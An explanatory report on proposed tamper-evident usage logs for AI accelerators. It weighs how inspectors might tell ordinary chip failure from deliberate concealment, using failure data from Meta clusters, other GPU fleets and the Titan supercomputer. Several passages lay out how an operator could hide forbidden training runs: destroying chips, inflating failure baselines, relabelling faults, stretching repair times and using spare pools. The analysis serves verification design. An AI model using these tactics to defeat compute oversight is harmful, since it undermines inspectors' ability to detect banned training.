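# Missing AI Chip Usage Logs: Telling Hardware Failure from Concealment

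## How AI chips would record their use, and how the records can be lost

In proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI), a usage log is a tamper-evident record of when a computer chip ran and what kind of work it did. The chip or another machine keeps the log. The chips are accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. NVIDIA's H100 is one example. The operator (the company or state that runs the chips) would have to account for every one. An inspector, meaning whatever body has the right to read the logs, would use them to check that nobody had trained a model in breach of a law or treaty.

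Chips also break, and a broken chip's log may be lost. The resulting gap in the records looks much the same to an inspector whether the chip wore out or the operator destroyed it on purpose. Inspectors would need to decide how many such gaps ordinary breakage can explain and what they may conclude about the rest. Nobody has yet had to settle this in practice, since usage logs of this kind are mostly still proposals.

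### Why inspectors would look at the chips

An AI model is physically a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly, and its size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), on which much of the later work on usage logs builds, gives the speed of one H100 chip as 10^15 operations a second. The paper's projected Chinchilla-1T model would need 1.27 × 10^26 operations, or 1.47 million H100-days. Even with every chip running at full speed, that would take about 4,000 chips for a year or about 16,000 for three months. Large models also need many chips because their weights do not fit on one device. The operator splits the weights into pieces called shards, puts one on each chip, and has the chips exchange results after every step.

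Large training runs happen in big buildings that use a lot of power. Governments can find these buildings, but they cannot see from outside what the chips are doing. Forbidden training needs the same hardware as permitted training and may differ only in its code and data. Shavit compares this to uranium, which the same centrifuges can enrich for power stations or for bombs. This is why there is interest in records from the chips themselves. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists chip activity logs among the things that inspectors could check on site.

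Shavit's design also assumes that the operator is a "covert adversary", one that would break the rules only if it could still appear to keep them. Because such an operator would not openly refuse inspection, it would need an excuse for missing logs, and a failed chip is a fairly good one.

### Shavit's design, step by step

The scheme starts with firmware, the low-level software that runs on a chip beneath the operator's own programs. The chip runs only firmware that the chipmaker has cryptographically signed, and the chipmaker signs only versions that keep logs.

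At random moments, this firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand. The copy goes to an ordinary processor next to the accelerator, which saves it in storage that the operator controls. The firmware then runs the copied weights through a fixed mathematical function that produces a short string of digits, called a hash. In practice, only those exact weights will produce that hash, and nobody can work out the weights from it, so the hash identifies the weights while letting the operator keep its model secret.

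Shavit gives two options for where the firmware then puts the hash. The chip can store it in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a central server that the inspector trusts. If the chip uses a server, it may not resume work until the server acknowledges receipt.

Later, the inspector picks a random sample of chips from a directory of chips and their owners. The inspector checks each chip's serial number, reads its hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The operator must then hand over the weights that match each hash, along with a training transcript (the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model) showing how those weights were produced. The two sides check the transcript by re-running parts of the training on machines they both trust. A sample is enough because the inspector needs only one revealing snapshot to detect a forbidden run.

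Shavit's calculations assume that each chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average, so a chip running for thirty days straight has about a 5% chance of saving none. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research institute RAND, suggests that the chip keep a secure count of the records it has made and report that count under its own signature. An inspector could then tell an empty log, which comes with a signed count of zero, from a missing one, where the chip returns nothing.

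### Where the log is kept

The choice between chip and server looks like a detail of engineering, but it decides what survives when a chip dies.

With a server, everything the chip sent before it failed is safe, except at most one hash that was still in transit. The acknowledgement rule also limits the harm from a lost connection, because a chip that cannot reach the server stops at its next snapshot instead of running unrecorded. Baker and colleagues describe a looser variant, in which chips send their records periodically and lose some functions if they do not receive confirmation in time.

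If a chip stores its own logs, destroying the chip can destroy every record made since the last inspection. Shavit recommends on-chip storage for data centres that have no link to the outside world. These are likely to be secretive sites, including military ones, so the logs most at risk may be the ones an inspector would most like to read. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a version in which logs stay on site and nobody reads them unless an incident calls for it, "somewhat like a 'black box' on airplanes". Unlike a flight recorder, which engineers build to survive a crash, a log in an accelerator's own memory has no such protection unless a designer adds it.

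Baker and colleagues mention an even more fragile arrangement that keeps the records in ordinary memory, where a power cut erases them without harming the chip.

The server holds only the hash, while the weights needed to interpret it remain in the operator's storage with the training transcript. If those disks fail, the inspector still knows that the chip took a snapshot but can no longer establish what the snapshot shows. Disk failure and chip failure therefore cause different losses, and a rule on missing logs would have to cover both.

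Another method, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, does not rely on any single log. Each record includes the amount of computing time it covers, and the inspector compares the sum with what all the operator's chips could have done. If the operator hides a record, the sum falls short. But the comparison clearly reveals missing records only if the operator claims to have run its chips nearly all the time. Every chip the operator reports as broken lowers the expected total, whether or not the breakdown is real.

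### What exists, and what the law requires

Much of the technology for recording chip use does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues report that a developer has released a limited, open-source version of signed workload records, but they expect operators to be able to bypass on-chip methods until hardware security improves substantially. Shavit leaves two large problems open: how to prove that a training transcript is genuine, and how to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. Until someone solves the second problem, some chips would have to stay exempt from logging.

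Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in verification features would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. For years, an operator's data centers would contain both chips that keep logs and older chips that can't, so inspectors would have to record in their register which chips are which.

No statute or international agreement appears to require on-chip usage logs as of early December 2026. This is most certain for the United States, where the closest measure is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were circulating revised language from this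 and other chip bills for the annual defence bill. Two days later, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still only considering the bills.

The Chip Security Act concerns where a chip is, not what it computes. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and signals that reveal a chip's location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, whose central requirement is that exported chips carry a mechanism allowing "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions the provision that comes closest to covering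 usage, an instruction to the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse. Even tracking location has met resistance. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", although Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's people told him privately that the company could implement them. A requirement to record what customers compute would presumably meet more resistance.

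Petrie and Aarne note that counts of training operations have become part of both European and American AI regulation. But a developer can supply a count from its own records, without a log on any chip.

No inspector has ever ruled on a missing AI chip usage log, and there is no case law or enforcement record. Analysis of the subject relies on proposals, data on how often chips fail, and comparisons with fields that have dealt with missing records for decades.

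### Innocent and guilty causes

Suppose that the logs did exist and some of them were missing. Each thing that an inspector might find has at least two explanations.

| What the inspector finds | Innocent cause | Guilty cause |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is there but will not start | It failed in service | The operator destroyed it |
| The chip works but its log is unreadable | The log memory failed | Someone disabled the logging |
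| The server received nothing for months | The chip was switched off or in repair, or the site lost its connection | Someone bypassed the firmware and kept the chip running |
| The operator cannot produce the chip | Staff scrapped it and did not update the register | The operator hid it and runs it elsewhere |
| Fire or flood has ruined a whole hall | An accident | Arson, or a real accident that the operator blames for chips that were never in the hall |

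The case in the second row is the easiest for the inspector. Shavit argues for physical inspection because most attacks on a chip's hardware leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide, so an inspector can examine a working chip with a suspicious log for signs of tampering. This argument is weaker the more damaged the chip is, because marks on a chip that has been through a fire don't suggest tampering the way they would on a healthy chip.

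An inspector must also confirm that a charred board is the chip it is claimed to be and not a cheaper one from the scrap bin. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that basic serial numbers would not stop a determined cheater. It proposes identifiers secured by, for example, a secret key inside the chip, and considers them feasible in one to three years. However, a chip that no longer starts cannot use its key to prove its identity.

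The safeguards can also cause records to be lost. For the strictest uses, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when it detects tampering. If the sensor misfires, an honest operator is left with a disabled chip and an alarm that wrongly suggests tampering. Petrie and Aarne ask that such false positives be rare.

### Footnote 22, and the terms for judging a gap

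Shavit addresses part of this problem in one sentence of footnote 22. If a large number of one operator's chips are "lost or destroyed beyond recognition", the inspector or an international consortium can investigate whether the operator is lying. In the footnote, Shavit calls this scenario rare but does not specify how many chips count as a large number, what evidence would clear the operator, or what follows if the investigation is inconclusive.

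It also covers only mass loss. When chips fail a few at a time, Shavit requires only that someone keep the ownership directory up to date as chips are resold or damaged. Once the directory lists a chip as destroyed, random sampling can no longer select it. Losing a few chips this way hides little, since one surviving snapshot from the same run can still expose the run. But if the losses included every chip from a run, they could hide it.

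Existing rules of thumb about uncooperative operators are of little help when an operator lets inspectors in, hands over a box of burnt boards and answers every question, because it has refused nothing. Shavit treats a refusal to comply as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit, and Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear non-proliferation does something similar.

A missing log is one that should exist for a registered chip and period but that nobody can produce or read. The baseline is the number of missing logs expected from ordinary failure over a stated period, and the shortfall is the number of missing logs above that baseline. For example, if an operator with 10,000 chips has a baseline of 50 missing logs a quarter and reports 58, the shortfall is 8. If chips fail independently, this is unremarkable, because chance alone typically moves a count of 50 up or down by about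 seven. A report of 150 would be hard to explain by chance, though a faulty batch of chips or a badly estimated baseline could still account for it.

The amount of computing left unexplained also matters. It is measured in chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip available for one day. If 100 chips have no logs for 30 days, 3,000 chip-days are unexplained. On Shavit's figures, that is about four-fifths of what it would take to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on H100s, but roughly 0.2% of what Chinchilla-1T would need. Whether a gap is alarming therefore depends on the size of the training run that the rules forbid.

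A false alarm occurs when the inspector treats ordinary failure as concealment. Lowering the threshold for suspicion catches more concealment but produces more false alarms.

The burden of proof depends on whether the rules include a presumption, which treats a fact as true until the other side disproves it. For example, the rules could presume that a chip without a log took part in forbidden training. Inspectors would then not have to show what a burnt chip was computing, which may be impossible, but an honest operator would have to show that the chip was not used for forbidden training, which may also be impossible.

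## Meta's training clusters and other fleets: how often AI chips fail

A baseline for missing logs must start with the number of chips that fail permanently in a given period. Operators almost never publish that number, but they do publish how often their training jobs stop. The best-known record of these stoppages comes from Meta.

### The Llama 3 run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its largest language model on 16,384 H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of accelerator). Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for firmware upgrades or changes of settings, and the other 419 were unexpected. In training at this scale, all the chips work in step, so one bad GPU can force the whole job to restart from its last saved copy.

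The team attributed 148 of the unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside each GPU's processor. Other GPU parts accounted for 48, software bugs for 54, and network switches and cables for 35. Most of the rest were unplanned maintenance or faults elsewhere in the servers.

The table lists 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions as 30.1%, but that is 35%. The percentage is probably the mistake, because the counts add up to exactly 419 while the percentages add up to only about 95%. The error carries over into the text, where the team attributes 58.7% of unexpected interruptions to GPU problems. The counts give 268 out of 419, or 64%.

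Using the counts, the annual rate of interruptions from faulty GPUs is

148 × 365 / (16,384 × 54) ≈ 0.061

or about 6 per 100 chips per year. Adding the memory faults makes it about 9, and all 419 interruptions make about 17.

Meta based the 6% on how many times the job stopped, so it isn't the share of chips that die in a year. One bad GPU can stop a job several times before anyone removes it, and a GPU that stopped the job once may have worked again after a reset. But the count leaves out any GPU that broke while it wasn't part of the job. Meta did not publish how many GPUs it replaced.

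Even people who know the subject well can count planned stops as failures. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a paper on simulating cluster failures, has two co-authors at Meta, yet it cites the run as 466 "failures", 78% of them due to hardware. The 466 includes 47 planned stops, and Meta's 78% refers only to the other 419.

A second widely used figure is one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, from Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*. It isn't independent evidence, because a footnote derives it from the same Llama 3 data by dividing the run's GPU-days by its 419 interruptions. Those include interruptions caused by software bugs and network cables, so an inspector who took the figure as a rate of chip failure would expect 17.5% of an operator's chips to fail each year, nearly three times what the faulty-GPU count supports.

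### Meta's figures two years later

Meta has reported a lower interruption rate since the Llama 3 run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server.

The causes changed more than the total did. Memory is now the top cause, with 155 of 678 interruptions (22.9%), and faulty GPU computation has dropped to fourth, with 50 (7.4%). That is roughly 2.4 memory interruptions and 0.8 faulty-GPU interruptions per 100 chips a year, compared with 3 and 6 for Llama 3. Some of the drop may be relabelling, since a few GPU faults now appear under "PCIe device", named after the connection between a GPU and the rest of its server. But even if all 122 interruptions in that category were GPU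 faults, the combined rate for memory and GPU faults would be about 5 per 100 chips a year, down from 9.

So if regulators had set a baseline in 2024 from the faulty-GPU count, it would have been almost eight times too high by 2026. An operator with 10,000 chips could have attributed about 610 lost chips a year to hardware failure, while the newer count supports about 80.

Salpekar and colleagues credit the improvement partly to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolating a suspect GPU takes it out of the job before it can cause another interruption. This reduces the number of interruptions but may well increase the number of chips out of service, which is what an inspector would care about. Interruptions can also far outnumber broken machines. In the same job, Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or impossible numerical results to just seven servers.

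The failure rate per server also seems to rise with cluster size. Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs is one failure every 18 minutes, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the rate for 32,000 GPUs.

### Errors, servers and one replaced GPU

Studies of other fleets count different things. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied the numbered codes that NVIDIA's driver software logs for GPU errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. After merging repeats that came within five seconds of each other, they counted 63,253 errors from 848 GPUs over 855 days, or about 32 per GPU per year.

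Delta's total of 32 errors per GPU is not a count of lost GPUs. A single type of memory error made up 61% of the total. It occurred on only four GPUs, and one of them produced 99% of those errors. Another 30% of the total were errors that faulty user programs can also trigger. Cui and colleagues mention replacement only in passing. They report that six GPUs had uncorrectable memory errors during the machine's testing phase and that staff "likely" replaced them, but they don't give a count of replacements.

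*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats IBM's figure that 2–5% of nodes (servers) have a hardware failure each month. If each node has eight GPUs and each failure involves one of them, this would be 3 to 7.5 GPU failures per 100 chips per year. The true figure would be lower, since some of those failures are in disks or network cards. Reading "nodes" as "chips" inflates the rate eightfold. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, an NVIDIA conference talk, Hoffman and Smith (2026) call a 0.01% failure rate "a daily guarantee" above 10,000 GPUs, without giving a unit for the rate or defining a failure.

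Newer chips don't obviously fail less often. *From Detection to Recovery*, by the software company Lablup (2026), covers 504 of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, the generation after the H100. Lablup recorded 17 failure events in 55 days, ten of them with a GPU error code. Those ten work out to about 13 per 100 chips per year, double the Llama 3 rate for faulty GPUs, though ten events is a small sample. The listed remedies for the ten codes are restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server, not replacing the GPU.

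*DumpsterCluster* (2026) gives the clearest count of replaced GPUs. It reports 58 incidents in a year on a cluster of 128 old V100 GPUs. Fifty needed only a restart or reset, and the other eight needed a new part: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The paper gives an annual device failure rate of 6.25%, which is all eight parts divided by the number of GPUs. This rate almost exactly matches the Llama 3 figure, but only by coincidence, so neither confirms the other. For GPUs alone the rate is 1 in 128, or 0.8%, but with only one failure the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%.

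| Fleet | Unit of the count | Published figure | Per 100 chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 run | Interruptions, all unexpected causes | 419 in 54 days | 17 |
| Meta, Llama 3 run | Interruptions from faulty GPUs | 148 in 54 days | 6 |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions, all causes | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 10 |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from faulty GPUs | 50 of 678 | 0.8 |
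| Delta | Logged errors | 63,253 in 855 days | 3,200 |
| IBM | Servers with a hardware failure | 2–5% per month | 3–7.5 at most |
| Lablup, B200 GPUs | Events with a GPU error code | 10 in 55 days | 13 |
| V100 cluster | GPUs replaced | 1 in a year | 0.8 |

### From a stopped job to an unreadable log

An inspector needs data on chips whose logs nobody can read. Published data is most plentiful on interruptions, and it quickly gets scarcer for faults that take a chip out of service, then for chips replaced for good, and then for chips with unreadable logs.

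The table shows plenty of data on interruptions, but these data are the least informative about logs, because a job can stop without any chip being damaged.

Data on faults that take a chip out of service is partial, and nearly all of it counts servers rather than chips. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how two Meta clusters, with 24,000 A100 GPUs between them, handle these faults. Automatic checks run on each server every five minutes. If a server fails a serious check, for instance because a GPU has become inaccessible, the scheduler removes the server at once and moves its jobs elsewhere. If the failure is less serious, the scheduler removes the server when its current job ends. Either way, all eight of the server's GPUs go out of use, including the ones that work.

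Kokolis and colleagues also found that when a server lost contact with a GPU over the PCIe connection, the GPU itself often had not logged the matching error code. The code was missing in 57% of these cases on the larger cluster and 37% on the smaller one, which makes it hard to treat a missing error code as a sign of concealment.

*InfiniteHBD* (2025) uses a 160-day record from a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, in which an average of 3.83% of the servers, or about 14 of 360, were faulty at any given time. The 99th percentile was 7.22%, or about 26 servers. New fleets can be much worse. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a fleet of around 2,000 accelerators early in their working life, of which 86.3% were available in the first month and 98.3% in the last, about five months later.

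Little data exists on how many AI chips are permanently replaced, beyond the one V100 and the handful of GPUs at Delta. The only figure for Meta's clusters is that technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often on the larger cluster as on the smaller one. A long record exists for Titan, an older supercomputer, whose GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, according to *GATE* (2025). No chipmaker or cloud company appears to publish the share of AI chips that customers return under warranty. Epoch AI notes that manufacturers rarely disclose failure data, which is partly why it relied on Meta's.

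A GPU that a technician replaces may turn out to be fine or may go back into use after repair, so a replacement doesn't always mean the chip has failed permanently.

There is no data on how often a chip's log becomes unreadable, because the logs don't exist yet. If logs were kept on the chip rather than on a server, the number lost would depend on which parts of the chip survive a fault. The number lost to ordinary wear would be at most roughly the number of chips that fail permanently, leaving aside fires and cases where the log memory fails on an otherwise healthy chip.

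At the published rates, an operator with 10,000 chips could have anywhere from about 80 permanent failures a year (the V100 rate) to about 900 (the Llama 3 rate for faulty GPUs plus memory). The earlier example's baseline of 50 missing logs a quarter falls within this range, as would 20 or 200 a quarter.

### Repair times and spare pools

An inspector who visits on a particular day will find some chips away for repair. How many depends on the failure rate and on how long each repair takes:

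chips away = faults per day × days per repair

In a fleet of 10,000 chips with 9 faults per 100 chips per year, about 2.5 chips fail per day. If repairs take five days, around 12 chips are away at any time. If they take sixty days, about 150 are. An operator could therefore account for twelve times as many absent chips, without claiming that more had failed, if its repairs took sixty days or it said they did.

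Most published repair times are assumptions. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) assume three or five days to recover failed hardware and call this "perhaps on the low-side". Epoch AI assumes one day to replace a server and calls that pessimistic. Pattabiraman and colleagues use 30 minutes for an automated repair and three days for a manual one, but say these values are illustrative and aren't Meta's real settings. Delta's average of 0.3 hours is estimated from records, but it mostly reflects servers that needed a reboot. For the early-life accelerators in *SIGMA*, repair time depended mainly on the schedule of the outside firm that serviced them.

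An inspector can still read the log of a chip that comes back from repair, so a slow repair delays the inspection but doesn't necessarily destroy the log. Chips that never come back are harder to deal with. Pattabiraman and colleagues describe what usually happens to a failed server. It first goes through automated tests and repair, and if these don't fix it, a technician looks at it. If it keeps failing, the operator retires it. Some servers return to work still faulty, and the operator may retire others that had nothing wrong with them.

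Operators keep spare servers to replace machines that are out of service. Lablup's cluster had 3 spares out of 63 servers. Cui and colleagues estimate that a month-long job using all of an 800-GPU system would need 5–20% extra capacity, depending mainly on how fast it recovers from a failure. Epoch AI's figure is lower, at 480 spare servers for a million GPUs, which is under 1%. Pattabiraman and colleagues distinguish "warm standbys", which stay powered on inside the job and take over immediately, from a separate spare pool whose servers run other work until needed.

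Spares keep a declared training run at full speed while chips disappear from it, so an inspector can't tell from the run's pace that any are missing. Spares are also numerous enough to support a large run themselves. An operator with 100,000 chips and 5% spares has 5,000 working chips standing by, more than the roughly 4,000 that Shavit's projected Chinchilla-1T run would need for a year. Because spares work, they should have logs, and an inspector has good reason to ask for those logs before looking at the dead chips.

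NVIDIA's recent rack-scale systems connect up to 72 GPUs so closely that a training job can treat them as one unit, while older servers connected eight. Arfeen and colleagues expect these systems to fail more often because they contain more memory, cables and other parts, but they had no failure records from one to test this. They also calculate that if jobs use the GPUs in groups of 64 and 0.1% of the GPUs have failed, only 94% of the fleet is still available. An inspector would then see dozens of working but idle chips for each broken one, though the working chips can still produce a log showing they were idle.

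### When the operator supplies the baseline

Almost every figure above comes from the company or laboratory that ran the chips. This is fine for engineering but awkward for inspection, because the baseline failure rates would excuse missing logs from the same operators that supplied them.

A cloud company today wants customers to think its machines are reliable. Under an inspection regime, it would benefit from a reputation for fragile chips, because inspectors who expect more failures would question fewer missing logs. Even an honest operator would have this incentive, since a higher expected failure rate would protect it from false alarms.

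The operator wouldn't need to lie, because it decides much of what counts as a failure. Lablup notes that operators exclude servers from jobs for confirmed faults, for poor performance or as a precaution, so exclusions don't correspond one-to-one with defects. In its cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. An operator also chooses how many failures to tolerate before retiring a server. Lowering that threshold is a normal engineering decision, and it increases the number of chips that leave the fleet.

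Predictive maintenance gives operators further discretion over when to remove chips. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, that warns of GPU failures before they happen. In production, 80% of its alerts for one type of memory fault proved correct within two days. The other 20% flagged GPUs that hadn't failed in that time, so an operator that acted on every alert would have a documented, sincere reason to take working chips out of service.

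The inspector can't easily settle the matter from the operator's monitoring data either. Sun and colleagues found that some of the readings ByteDance collects from its GPUs can be missing for days at a time. They also attributed 41% of the cluster's repair tickets to hardware, 13% to the building or its environment and 46% to software. These shares don't give a failure rate per chip, and an operator could inflate its reported hardware losses by sorting the tickets a little differently.

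Honest fleets differ a lot, which makes it hard to identify a dishonest operator by pooling data from many operators and looking for the outlier. Arfeen and colleagues cite a cluster of 16,000 A100s in which the failure rate varied sevenfold. Meta's two research clusters, built to the same design, differed threefold in GPU swaps, which the company thought might come from heavier workloads. The chip model matters as well. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that the time between memory errors is 3.2 times shorter for H100s than for A100s. Yet at Delta the H100s had far fewer errors overall than the older GPUs, probably because hardly anyone was using them yet.

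A useful comparison would therefore have to match chips by model, age and workload. The workload is what the missing log would have recorded.

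## The Titan supercomputer's GPU failures over seven years

The fullest public record of permanent GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from late 2012 until August 2019, mostly on scientific simulations. Each of its 18,688 nodes had one NVIDIA K20X GPU, so a lost node usually meant a lost GPU. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) studied how long the GPUs lasted in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* and published their data and code. Other statisticians have since reanalysed the data, including Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), who report in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* that more than 30,000 GPUs served in Titan over its life, far more than the 18,688 it could hold at once.

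### The wave of 2015 to 2017

Titan's GPUs were very reliable at first. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that early failures occurred once every seven days, when the laboratory had projected one a day. The rate began to climb in July 2015. Double-bit errors, which are memory faults that the hardware can detect but not correct, stopped 58 jobs in 2015 and another 47 in the first two months of 2016. At the peak, Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day.

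Oak Ridge decided to replace GPUs before they failed as well as after. It had replaced about 8,500 by early 2017 and 9,500 by that July, or 51% of the machine's GPUs. It couldn't replace the rest because NVIDIA no longer made the K20X, and even getting the 9,500 required searching for old stock and manufacturing some new units.

Oak Ridge, NVIDIA and Cray, which built Titan, did not trace the failures to a resistor on the GPU's circuit board until late 2016. *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* (Wang, Oral and colleagues) reports that the resistor wasn't sulfur-resistant, so silver sulfide formed on it and eventually broke the circuit. The GPU then stopped permanently. This could happen whenever the power was on, even if the GPU wasn't computing. The processor itself wasn't defective, but technicians couldn't easily repair the board, so they swapped the whole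 module.

So for more than a year, Oak Ridge was losing GPUs at a rising rate and could not have told an inspector why.

Titan had experienced shared defects before. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports three rounds of rework on the GPUs, two of them on the mechanical assembly. Early on, Oak Ridge Today reported that about 20,000 connectors between the CPUs and GPUs had too much gold, which made the solder crack. HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* reports that Titan completed 92–93% of its work in a 14-day stress test that required 95%.

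### Measuring lifetimes when most GPUs never fail

The average life of 2.8 years reported in *GATE* can't describe Titan's GPUs as a whole, because 9,188 of the older ones were still in place in July 2017, more than four years after Titan started up. The 2.8-year figure may be an average over only the GPUs that failed, which would leave out the ones that lasted longest.

Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this mistake. It produces a curve showing the share of units still working at each age. Suppose 100 GPUs start together:

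1. At one year, two fail. The share still working drops to 98%.
2. At eighteen months, the operator removes 40 GPUs that still work, leaving 58.
3. At two years, two of the 58 fail. A GPU that got this far had a 56/58 chance of surviving this step, so the share still working is 0.98 × 56/58, or 94.6%.

In general, the share surviving to age t is

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every age up to t at which a GPU failed

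where d is the number of GPUs that failed at that age and n is the number still working and under observation just before. This is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. The 40 removed GPUs are "censored", meaning that nobody knows when they would have failed, only that they lasted at least eighteen months. They count in n until they leave. If the analyst dropped them from the data altogether, the failure rate would come out at 4 in 60, or 6.7%. If the analyst assumed they all lasted two years, it would be 4%. The Kaplan-Meier answer is 5.4%.

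GPUs still running when Titan shut down are censored in the same way. Min and colleagues analysed the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016, leaving out the newer ones because they failed for different reasons and too rarely to model. Of the older GPUs, 3,093 failed with double-bit errors and 1,127 went "off the bus", meaning the node's CPU lost contact with the GPU. The other 15,099, or 78%, are censored. A GPU that has failed in one way can't later fail in the other, so when Min and colleagues estimate one type of failure, they treat GPUs that failed in the other way as censored too.

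Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 GPUs by July 2017, but the older GPUs had only 4,220 recorded failures in total, including any after that date. So at least about 5,300 of the replaced GPUs, more than half, apparently had neither type of failure on record and still worked when technicians removed them. If those GPUs had stored usage logs, an inspector could have expected to read nearly all of the logs.

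The preventive replacements also cause a statistical problem, because Kaplan-Meier assumes that censored units would have failed at the same rate as those left in service. Oak Ridge chose which GPUs to replace by asking NVIDIA which ones were most likely to fail, so the removed GPUs were probably worse than average. An uncorrected curve would overstate the older GPUs' durability.

### Separating location from age

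Titan's 200 cabinets stood in 8 rows of 25. Each cabinet held three stacked cages, and cooling air reached the bottom cage first. Testing whether the upper GPUs failed sooner because they were hotter requires comparing GPUs of the same age.

Ostrouchov and colleagues did this with the Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard at a given age is the rate at which GPUs fail among those that have reached that age. The model writes it as

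h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

where h₀(t) is how the hazard changes with age for every GPU, x describes the GPU's position, and β measures how much position matters. Whenever a GPU fails, the model compares its position with those of all the GPUs still working at the same age. For example, if a third of the surviving GPUs are in the top cage but half of the failures happen there, top-cage GPUs are failing at twice the rate of the others. Age can't explain this, because the comparison is always between GPUs of equal age.

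Min and colleagues used a different kind of model, in which a GPU's position stretches or shortens its expected life. They found that GPUs in the top cage failed sooner than those below, especially by going off the bus, and that GPUs in the row near a wall failed sooner than those next to open space, where heat could escape more easily. *SSH-Net* (2026), which applies a neural network to the same data, also shows lower survival in the top cage. The cooling explanation fits less well within each group of four nodes, where the lower nodes failed sooner, the reverse of the pattern across cages.

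Workload also affected failures. A resistor could corrode on an idle board, but busy boards ran hotter. The pattern of failures across the columns of cabinets matched the order in which the network connected them more closely than their physical order. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a summary of the original study, attributes this to the scheduler, which gave some parts of the machine more jobs than others.

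NVIDIA built a model that used the GPUs' age, position and exposure to heat to predict which ones would fail next. It was over 90% accurate when failures peaked.

### Whether Titan followed the bathtub curve

Reliability engineers often expect failure rates to follow a "bathtub curve". The rate starts high because units with manufacturing defects fail early, stays low and flat for years while failures are mostly random, and then rises as parts wear out. If AI chips followed this curve, an inspector would expect more missing logs from very new and very old chips.

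At first sight, Titan followed it. It had trouble during installation, then a few quiet years, then a steep rise at about three and a half years. The estimates in Min and colleagues' model show how steep. They imply a Weibull shape parameter of about 5 for GPUs that went off the bus and about 7 for the main group of double-bit errors. (A shape of 1 means that the hazard is constant, and anything above 1 means that it rises with age.)

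But the rise came from a bad resistor, and there is no sign that the GPU chips were wearing out. Double-bit failures also clustered in two separate periods. The earlier cluster coincides with the off-the-bus failures, and Min and colleagues suggest that the two may share a cause. The resistor's manufacturing defect took three years to produce the wave of failures, whereas the bathtub curve places failures from manufacturing defects at the start of a part's life.

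An inspector who projected the failure rate from Titan's first two years forward unchanged would have expected far too few failures by the fourth. A standard wear-out curve would have been wrong about the replacement GPUs. In a simplified calculation, Zimmer and colleagues assume that the 9,500 newer GPUs together lost one node a day, while the 9,188 older ones lost five.

### What a simple test would have concluded

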